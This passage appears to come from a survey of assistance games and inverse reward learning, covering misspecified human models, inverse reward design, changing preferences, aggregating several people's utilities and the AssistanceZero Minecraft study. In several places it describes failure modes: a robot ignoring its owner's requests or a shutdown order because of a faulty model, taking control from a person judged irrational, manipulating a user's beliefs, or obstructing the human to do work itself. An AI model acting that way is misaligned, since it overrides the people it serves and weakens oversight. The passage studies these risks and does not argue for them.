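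Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Neither does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns any number to each state. This gives the person a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when she leaves, so her total changes by the same amount whatever she does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these two kinds of change and by changes that leave each action's average reward the same.

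Other ambiguity matters, such as when she always takes a biscuit and the robot can't tell whether she would rather have an apple or nothing when the tin is empty. It could find out by watching her on an evening without biscuits, or by learning from her mistakes when there are some. If she is noisily rational and prefers an apple to nothing, she will mistakenly take an apple more often than she mistakenly takes nothing. With the right noisily rational model and the exact frequency of each of her actions, the robot can work out how she ranks every policy. *Human irrationality* (2021) likewise found in simulations that irrational behaviour sometimes makes a person's rewards easier to infer, provided that the robot knows what kind of irrationality it is.

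### Telling what somebody wants from how she errs

A robot that does not know how a person errs has a worse problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a robot that has to infer both a person's reward function R and her planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. They assumed that the robot already knows what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if applying p to R produces exactly that behaviour.

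They constructed three such explanations, which can be applied to the biscuits:

| Planner | Reward function | Why she takes a biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She wants biscuits |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid biscuits and always does what she least wants |
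| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and takes biscuits anyway |

The three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, but a robot that believed the first would buy biscuits and one that believed the second would throw them out. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

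Most people would dismiss the second and third explanations as absurd. One justification is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

In any explanation that fits her, applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour in one short step, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The three explanations in the table consist of that program and a few extra lines, so they are all among the simplest. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, experiments have found that showing people an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than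 for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for, but do not prove, their conjecture that such details make a reasonable explanation longer than the absurd ones.

Their result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. The true explanation of her behaviour, whatever it is, has a counterpart with a minus sign in front of the reward function and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. The robot therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether she wants something or its exact opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation was a single character.

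They also give a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. Her reward function in the second case is exactly the negative of her reward function in the first. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might be able to tell which was true, but only if they knew what each part of it stood for.

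People often agree in their everyday judgments of what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that designers need to build such "normative assumptions" into a robot. Their theorem does not show how many assumptions the robot would need. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want may be enough to rule out the anti-rational planner. Deciding whether a nightly biscuit is a pleasure or a lapse takes a much more detailed account of human psychology.

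The wrong assumption could also lead a robot to misunderstand its own influence. If a manipulative advertisement gets somebody to buy a product, a robot that assumes she is always rational will conclude that she likes it. Assuming that she is irrational is also dangerous. Milli and colleagues had shown that a robot with the right model can serve a person better by disobeying her mistaken orders. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same reasoning might lead a robot to take control away from an irrational person altogether.

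### How much a small error in the model matters

Designers could tolerate a slightly wrong model of people if it led only to slightly wrong conclusions about what they want. One kind of error hardly affects those conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can be completely wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank policies as she does. If the shopping robot assumed α = 3 when the true value was 1, it would estimate all her preferences at a third of their real strength. Milli and colleagues had noted that this leaves the robot's decisions unchanged.

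In 2024 Skalse and Abate found that other errors can do much more damage. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. In some cases, even a tiny error about a person's discount factor leads the robot to infer a reward function whose distance from hers is at least 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it. They regard 0.5 as a very large error.

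For example, a household robot's owner can spend 95 minutes tidying today to save 100 minutes tomorrow. She values a minute tomorrow at 0.94 of a minute today, so tidying today is worth 94 − 95 = −1, and she usually leaves it. The robot's model uses 0.96, which would make tidying today worth 96 − 95 = 1. To explain her behaviour, the robot has to infer an additional dislike of tidying today, equivalent to two minutes. If the job took 9,500 minutes and saved 10,000, the mistakenly inferred dislike would be equivalent to 200 minutes. The discount factor is wrong by only 0.02 in both cases, but the robot's error has no upper limit when large amounts now and later nearly cancel out. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary by much more than 0.02.

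Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how a person's actions affect the world. They also show that two people can behave almost identically while having nearly opposite reward functions. Suppose one person prefers biscuits to apples by 0.01 and another prefers apples to biscuits by 0.01. With α = 1, the first takes a biscuit on 50.25% of evenings and the second on 49.75%, so a robot would have to watch for tens of thousands of evenings to tell them apart. Confusing the two is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the scale ignores how strong a preference is, but in practice it would hardly bother either person.

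Skalse and Abate also define robustness strictly. A single pair of reward functions that the robot might confuse counts as a failure, even if it would get nearly all the others right. They accept that designers might avoid some of these results by limiting which reward functions the robot considers, as long as the set still includes the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that one can construct small biases in the human model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model, so that improving the model is sure to help. They tested these ideas with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one of the assumptions is obscure and that nobody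 has shown that it usually holds. They also object to Hong and colleagues' use of the numerical distance between reward functions to measure error. By that measure, doubling a reward function can move it far from the original even though it leads to the same decisions, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close.

Neither theory shows how large the error is likely to be in an ordinary case. *Human irrationality* compared a robot that had a correct model of each simulated person's irrationality with one that assumed everybody was noisily rational. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person on a grid can see at most four steps ahead. She walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't notice a larger one further away. The robot assumes she has considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as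 much to her as the distant one.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers also make mistakes when they write down a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the terrain she has in mind, but she doesn't think of lava. When the robot reaches lava, its reward function gives it no reason to go round, so it drives through and is destroyed.

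They propose that the robot should treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot assumes that she tends to write functions that lead to good results in the environments she designed them for:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w))

Here w̃ is the reward function she wrote and w is a candidate for the one she has in mind. V(w̃, w) is how well the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment scores under w, and β measures how skilled she is at writing reward functions. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each w.

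If Alice preferred grass to dirt, the function she wrote would have produced poor results in training, so the robot treats that as unlikely. But there was no lava in training, so her function would have worked equally well whether she hated lava, liked it or did not care. The function therefore doesn't change the robot's prior belief about lava.

Uncertainty about the value of lava may not be enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, and each step is worth −1. The direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, while the detour around the lava takes ten. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximised average reward would calculate −6 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, and would drive into the lava.

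Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot risk-averse, so that it avoids states whose reward is very uncertain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as judging each route by its worst possible reward or comparing it with a familiar reference point. In the example, the worst possible reward is −26 for the direct route and still −10 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

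In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot avoided lava even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. They also tested it with squares that one sensor read as the target and another read as grass. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the written reward function relied on only one of them. A robot that followed the function literally went to the ambiguous squares, while theirs went to a target that both sensors recognised.

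Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually too hard. As a shortcut, the robot can work out what it would have done in training with the written function, treat this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it, and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The higher its estimate of the designer's skill, the more of these demonstrations it includes.

Inverse reward design needs a designer who can write a good reward function for at least some environments, and the robot needs information about which environments she had in mind. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, doubts that the first condition holds for a task as complex as running an economy, and notes that the method had so far worked only in simple grid worlds. Caution can also make a robot less useful. For example, a household robot that avoided everything its designer hadn't tested might not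 cross a new rug. According to Carroll, later versions let the robot ask the user for more information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still requires a prior over the possible reward functions, so someone has to decide beforehand how likely each one is.

### Better models and more kinds of evidence

Adding specific facts about human psychology can make the model of the person more accurate. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred these biases together with the person's preferences. In the shopping example, the robot treated each biscuit as an independent choice and so became 99% sure that its owner preferred biscuits. But somebody trying to eat more apples may give in to the same temptation night after night. If such a person takes a biscuit on 70% of evenings, each biscuit multiplies the odds that she prefers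 biscuits by only 0.73/0.70, or about 1.04, and after five evenings the robot is just 55% sure.

This is an improvement if she has a settled preference for apples and is giving in to temptation. The designer has to assume that someone can want apples and still usually eat biscuits, and has to supply the 70% figure. Carroll points out that there is no way to check whether such a model is correct.

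Another reply is to use several kinds of evidence. Nobody can demonstrate how to move a robot with ten arms, but most people could watch two recordings of one and say which they preferred. Different kinds of evidence may also go wrong in different ways. Suppose the owner asks the robot to stop buying biscuits. The robot assigns this request a probability of 90% if she prefers apples and 5% if she prefers biscuits, so the request divides the odds that she prefers biscuits by 18. A robot that allows for temptation is now only about 6% sure that she prefers biscuits, and it stops buying them. But a robot that assumes she is noisily rational started with odds of 148 to 1, so it is still 89% sure that she prefers biscuits. It therefore has a reason to ignore her, much as a robot with a faulty model may ignore an order to shut down.

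More evidence does not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem already assumes that the robot has complete information about what a person would do, including what she would say. To give her requests more weight than her snacking, designers must assume that the requests are a better guide to what she wants. That seems sensible for biscuits, but less so for somebody who tells her doctor what she thinks the doctor would like to hear.

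Designers could also learn the human model from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a flexible planner that starts noisily rational and adapts to fit the behaviour of somebody who makes systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann called it a promising first try. The starting point partly serves as a normative assumption, since a planner that stays close to noisy rationality will not become anti-rational.

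A planner can also learn from tasks whose goal is already known. Researchers might ask somebody to find the way out of a maze, record her mistakes, and use them to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. This can reveal biases that no designer had thought of. But it assumes that she was trying to get out of the maze, and that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in other settings.

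## Are preferences the right target, and whose should count?

A robot can allow for a person's mistakes only if she was trying to get something definite. Assistance games assume that she was, and that she has a single θ that ranks every outcome, which she knows from the start and keeps. Critics object that a person may have no complete ranking for the robot to discover, or that her ranking may change while the robot is serving her. A robot that serves several people also has to decide what to do when their rankings conflict.

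### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. Like Thornley's coffee robot, she may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

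A utility function leaves no room for such a gap, because one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal. A robot that assumes she has a θ will therefore fill the gap. It might estimate from her smaller choices that staying is worth 6 to her and leaving 7, and book the flight. Watching her for longer would only make it more confident in its estimate of a θ that does not exist.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) points out that assistance games can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Every θ in the robot's prior is a utility function, so the possibility that she has none starts with a probability of zero and stays there. Spizzirri bases his case on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights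 for a machine to learn. Spizzirri still considers Russell's approach a real improvement on fixed objectives.

A designer could reply by giving the robot a richer model, such as one that scores each option separately for clean floors and for quiet, and ranks one option above another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. If vacuuming scores 8 and 2, sweeping 4 and 7, and setting off the smoke alarm 0 and 0, the robot can rule out the smoke alarm without knowing how much quiet a clean floor is worth, and can ask its owner about the other two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models of this general kind.

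Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem. The robot still has to act, so it must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and nobody can answer questions about every decision. But if neither vacuuming nor sweeping is better, an arbitrary choice between them does little harm. An arbitrary choice would be serious for the emigrant, but she faces such a decision once or twice in her life and would hardly mind being asked.

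*Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels's column in the magazine Noema, prints Russell's response to critics who stress how much human values differ. Russell says that nobody he knows in the field wants to install a single universal set of values. He adds that moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, so a machine could resolve most of them the wrong way without catastrophe, whereas the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. This is a good answer if the aim is to avoid disaster, but it helps less with applying a theorem about maximising a person's utility to someone who has no utility function.

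### Norms for a machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. If a robot has only a record that its owner preferred one film to another, it can't determine whether she liked the jokes or the short running time, and therefore what to suggest next. They would treat preferences as evidence and align each system with norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does.

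For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant admits what it does not know about the person it is helping. It would help someone considering emigration learn about both countries, then leave the choice to her. It may give her lasting values priority over a passing request, and it may refuse to harm other people for her. They think RLHF already partly works this way, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than report what they would personally enjoy. They do not object to a single reward for a narrow job such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

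But norms can also conflict. Spizzirri makes this point about Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow written principles. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what the model should do when the two conflict. The norms of a good assistant have the same weakness. If somebody who has given up drinking asks for whisky, respecting her autonomy and respecting her lasting values lead to different answers, and the assistant needs to know how much each matters to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn what each user wants, so their proposal differs less from assistance games than it first appears. It adds rules about what counts as help, which somebody other than the user has to write.

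### Preferences that the machine can change

In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that social media systems push people towards extreme political views, which makes their clicks easier to predict, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. An argument about incentives can't support such a large claim. But the incentive is easy to demonstrate, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, demonstrates it formally.

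Their model, the dynamic-reward MDP, lets θ change. θ now stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how he judges what happens, and the transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so the machine's action a can alter both the world and the person. The reward for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), which depends on whose judgment the machine uses, and the person before the change may disagree with the person after it.

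In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 0. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, exposing him at every one of H steps is worth

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the system converts Bob in any run longer than two steps. The model assumes that the system already knows exactly what he thinks in both states of mind, so learning more about his preferences would not prevent this.

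Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | It converts him |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | It converts him even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
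| Natural shifts | The Bob who would have developed without the machine | It gives up on helping him improve on that, and can still influence him badly |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the machine must leave the course of his preferences unchanged | It often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at the present step, ignoring the future | It is less capable, and still offers clickbait |
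| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick the version, and the machine can still push Bob away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that could arise | It often allows only inaction |

There can be reason to change a person's preferences even when everything is judged by the initial ones, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he became one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though Derek, once a poet, would rate every further step at −10.

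Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious objective. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every θ that the person could come to have. Among these, the machine picks a policy that cannot be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. It will therefore influence people only in ways that all their possible selves would accept. The original Bob objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the machine does nothing.

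The numbers don't capture what makes an influence good or bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob hates running, and a coach gets him to love it. If the ratings are the same as in the conspiracy theory example, any objective that depends only on the ratings must treat the two influences alike, so it can't forbid the manipulation without also forbidding the coaching.

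Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which self should count. Machines might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. Letting people express preferences about the change itself is a promising addition. Someone might wish, for example, to be persuaded by arguments but never worn down by repetition. Their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and these wishes would not settle every case. In another example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard that instruction and order a burger.

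### Adding up what everybody wants

Russell proposes that a machine whose actions affect many people should learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary. A simple version would then maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. An action that affected only one community would reflect that community's preferences. Russell told Gardels that where communities conflict, there will have to be trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God makes the decision.

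The main argument for adding comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Assume that every person maximises expected utility, that the machine does too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Assume also that whenever everybody prefers one prospect to another, so does the machine. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

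An example shows what can go wrong with another rule. Ann and Ben share a robot that tries to make the worse-off of the two as well off as possible. It can give each of them a utility of 4, or toss a coin and give the winner 10 and the loser 0. Somebody always ends up with 0 after the toss, so the robot chooses the 4s. But the toss is worth 5 on average to each of them, so both would have preferred it. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, tells readers who dislike adding up utilities to learn to like it for this reason. ("CEV" is Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection.)

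Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because a person who didn't know whom she would turn out to be should assume she was equally likely to be anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only if the utilities are on a common scale. Doubling all of a person's utilities would change none of their choices, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which scale is right.

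Suppose the robot has a free hour. Ann most wants it to weed the garden, Ben most wants it to mend his bicycle, and both would be fairly happy if it cooked dinner.

| | Garden | Dinner | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | **12** | 10 |
| Total with Ben's numbers halved | **10** | 9 | 5 |
| Total with Ben's numbers doubled | 10 | 18 | **20** |

Any of the three can win, depending on the choice of units, and no observation of Ann and Ben could settle that choice. If Ben's numbers were a hundred times larger, the robot would always do as he wished. The philosopher Robert Nozick called someone like this a utility monster.

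The forum post suggests that designers agree on a way to normalise everybody's utilities before adding them, for example by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. This rule gives a definite answer, but the answer can be unfair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another who will become severely ill if the first doesn't wear one. If the only options are that the first person wears a mask or doesn't, the rule counts the inconvenience and the illness equally. Nearly everyone would give the illness more weight, which suggests that people can compare utilities in clear cases. But they do so by making a moral judgment that utility theory does not provide.

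People may also disagree about the facts. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell cites a result of his with Critch and Desai that addresses such disagreements. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. They can agree that the robot will give more weight to the preferences of whoever turns out to be right. If they start with equal weights and it rains, Ann's preferences then count four times as much as Ben's. Each accepts this beforehand because each expects to gain from it, though a person with poor information could end up with very little say.

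The slides also mention what Russell calls the Somalia problem. A robot that counted everybody equally would have little reason to stay and cook for its owner when strangers elsewhere needed help far more, so few people would buy one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the point to companies, arguing that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so.

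Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected negotiate the norms for each kind of system. Most users might enjoy a language model that copies published stories, for example, but the agreed rules could give copyright holders a veto. People can often agree on a rule like this without agreeing on a scale for everyone's welfare. Where people can't agree, the proposal is to use the norms they would hypothetically accept. A machine or its designers must then predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place, and the prediction depends on which theory of fair bargaining they use.

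### Malice, envy and future people

Some preferences concern other people's welfare. Suppose Ben's utility is his own welfare plus c times Ann's, while Ann cares only about herself. The robot's total is then

B + (1 + c)A

where A and B are their levels of welfare. If Ben is envious and c is −0.5, Ann's welfare counts half as much as his. If he is malicious enough for c to fall below −1, the robot can raise the total by making her miserable.

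In his slides, Russell proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy, which here means setting any negative c to 0. This gives up part of Harsanyi's argument, though most people would probably approve. Suppose Ann and Ben each subtract twice the other's welfare from their own. If both have a welfare of 5, each has a utility of 5 − 10 = −5. If both rise to 6, each has a utility of −6. They would both rather stay at 5, but a robot that ignored their envy would raise them to 6. This would overrule a unanimous preference, which violates the theorem's condition.

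It also fits poorly with Russell's insistence that designers should not put values into machines. In the Noema exchange he says that a person's right to life outweighs somebody else's religious belief that requires killing him. That is hard to dispute, but it is a value that the designer has to put in. The robot would also have to recognise envy. An employee who complains about a colleague's pay rise may be envious or may have noticed an injustice, and her complaint could sound the same either way.

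Kindness also raises a problem, because a person with many friends gets more of the robot's help than a person with none. If c is +0.5, for example, Ann's welfare counts one and a half times. In a comment on assistance games, Meaning Labs objects more generally that welfare can't be divided up person by person. In a couple, each partner's happiness may depend so closely on the other's that it makes little sense to work out separately what each wants and then merge the results.

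Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed set of people, but a machine that advised governments could affect who is born. Suppose one policy leads to 10 people with a welfare of 10 each, and another to 30 people with 4 each. The second has the larger total, 120 against 100, but the lower average. Parfit showed that maximising the total can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average also has odd results, since it counts against the birth of anyone slightly less happy than the people already there. Observation helps little here, because future people have not yet done anything for a machine to learn from, and what they come to want will depend partly on what the machine does now.

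### Why people might mislead the robot

In an ordinary assistance game, the human and the robot share a reward, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people, each with a private reward function. The robot watches what they do and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person wants it to maximise her own reward, so she may gain by exaggerating her preferences.

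Suppose Ann likes the house at 18 degrees and Ben likes it at 22. Each sets the thermostat for a day, and from then on the robot uses the average. If both are honest, it chooses 20. But if Ben sets the dial to 26, the average is 22, which is what he wants. Ann's best reply is to set it to 10, and Ben's best reply to that is 34. If the dial runs only from 14 to 30, Ann ends up at 14 and Ben at 30. The house stays at 22 because of the dial's limits, and the robot has learned almost nothing about what either of them prefers.

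Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can efficiently calculate how best to exaggerate when a system uses a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent manipulation. A better way of combining the demonstrations can't solve the problem in general either. They apply a theorem of the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which shows that the only methods that never reward strategic behaviour are those that limit the outcome to two possibilities, those that let one person decide, and random mixtures of the two. They compare the problem to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

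Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. If Ben has to sit in a room at 26 degrees to make his point, he may decide that it is not worth it. Let β be how heavily he weighs his own day with the thermostat against what the robot does later. If exaggerating always loses him at least d on the day and can never gain him more than M later, he will be honest whenever

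βd > M

With M = 5 and d = 2, β has to be above 2.5, though smaller values also help. In a vote between three options by three people, one third of a voter's possible preferences leave room for manipulation when the vote has no other consequences for her. The fraction falls to one ninth when she cares as much about the direct result of her own choice as about the result of the robot's. But the remedy works least well when the robot's later decisions matter most. If a robot will serve a household for twenty years after watching it for a week, everyone in the house has a good reason to put up with a week of discomfort to influence what it learns.

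Even honest behaviour may reveal too little about people's preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) proves that a robot which watches several people choose their favourites and then settles on one action can keep losing value at every step, however long it watches. For example, if Ann always weeds the garden and Ben always mends his bicycle, the robot never learns that both would have been fairly happy with dinner instead.

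The robot can learn more if it carries out a person's choice only when she has not chosen it before. Ann then has to work down her list, and dinner comes second. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a method based on this rule gives people an incentive to report their true rankings. The method also limits how far the robot can fall short of the best total, though the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of options. The proof assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, so the designer has already decided how to compare Ann with Ben before the robot starts to watch them.

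## Can assistance games be used to train real assistants?

Even a robot with one owner whose preferences are settled needs some way to compute its best policy. For years, researchers could solve only assistance games that involved a few recipes or a small grid. They can now solve much larger ones, and some have started to treat conversations with language models as assistance games.

### Why the games are hard to solve

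When a CIRL game is converted into a POMDP, the number of rules that the imaginary coordinator can give the human grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. Exact POMDP algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the number of options the coordinator has, so they can solve only very small games.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a shortcut that later appeared in Hadfield-Menell's thesis. Instead of listing all the rules, they calculate the human's best action for each goal. They start from a standard method that builds plans for the robot backwards from the last step. Each plan specifies an action to take now and a response to everything the human might do. A formula called a Bellman update calculates a plan's value from the values of its later parts.

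When the algorithm evaluates a plan, it already has the robot's response to each human action, which is all it needs to find the human's best action.

Suppose a sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes, and two steps remain. The robot plans to prepare meat now and then copy whatever the person has just prepared. If she wants a sandwich, she should start with bread, since the robot will add the second unit. If she wants soup, she should start with tomatoes and add the bread herself at the next step. The algorithm finds these first moves by checking each of her four actions for each of the two recipes. That takes eight checks, whereas the coordinator had to consider 16 rules. With ten recipes, the algorithm would need 40 checks and the coordinator would have to consider about a million rules.

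In symbols, the value of a plan σ in state s, when she wants θ, is

V(s, θ, σ) = R(s, θ) + γ Σ π(aᴴ | Q) × Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ)

where Q is the value of continuing with the plan after she takes action aᴴ, and π is the probability that she takes it. A perfectly rational human always takes the action with the highest Q. But the formula works for any human whose choices depend on Q, including a noisily rational one, whereas the original reduction to a POMDP assumed perfect rationality.

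Malik and colleagues proved that the new update still finds the best policy and reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor exponential in the number of possible goals. In their experiments, it made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster and improved the results of approximate methods, which consider only a sample of the beliefs the robot might come to hold.

The algorithm still has to list every possible goal, and the number of plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. Lazarski and Fisac consider such planning too slow for a robot that has to work out its response while someone waits.

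### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues studied a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. It is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubic blocks. A person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the plan of the house she is building. At each step, both players can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. This gives each of them more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

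Here θ is the plan of the house. If d is the smallest number of blocks that somebody would have to place or break to finish it, the shared reward for a step is

d before the step − d after the step

Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1. The assistant can dig the foundation knowing very little about θ, but it needs to know a lot about θ to add the decorations.

Suppose the assistant assigns probability p to a certain block belonging in an empty location. Placing the block gains a point if it is correct and loses a point if it is not, so it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. At p = 0.6 this is positive, so placing the block is a good idea even though it will lose a point two times out of five.

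This makes it hard to learn by trial and error. Laidlaw and colleagues first used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when high rewards have followed them. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, most of its early guesses were wrong and the reward also varied with the human's actions, so it learned to build almost nothing.

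Two adjustments helped a little. One gave the assistant extra encouragement to place correct blocks. The other rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this second adjustment could be dangerous, because the assistant may then have a reason to stop the human from working so that it can do the work itself.

### How AssistanceZero plans

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human. AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search, simulating many possible continuations. This requires a way to determine what each move leads to and who wins, which the rules of chess provide. But in an assistance game, what happens next depends on the human, and the reward depends on a θ that the assistant can't see.

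AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head proposes actions.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward head gives the probability of each kind of block at each location.
- The human action head predicts what the person will do next.

The tree search uses the last two in place of the missing rules. The reward head only has to produce 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of the 1,100 locations, rather than one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. It can represent that each of two windows has a 50% chance of being glass, but not that the two must match. However, because the reward counts blocks separately, this limitation does not affect the average reward for placing one of them.

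During training, the assistant helps a simulated person build many different houses. The policy head learns to propose the actions that the search selected, and the value head learns from the rewards that followed. The reward head learns from the true plans, which are available because the training program set up the game. The human action head learns from the simulated person's actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses that they had not seen in training:

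| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

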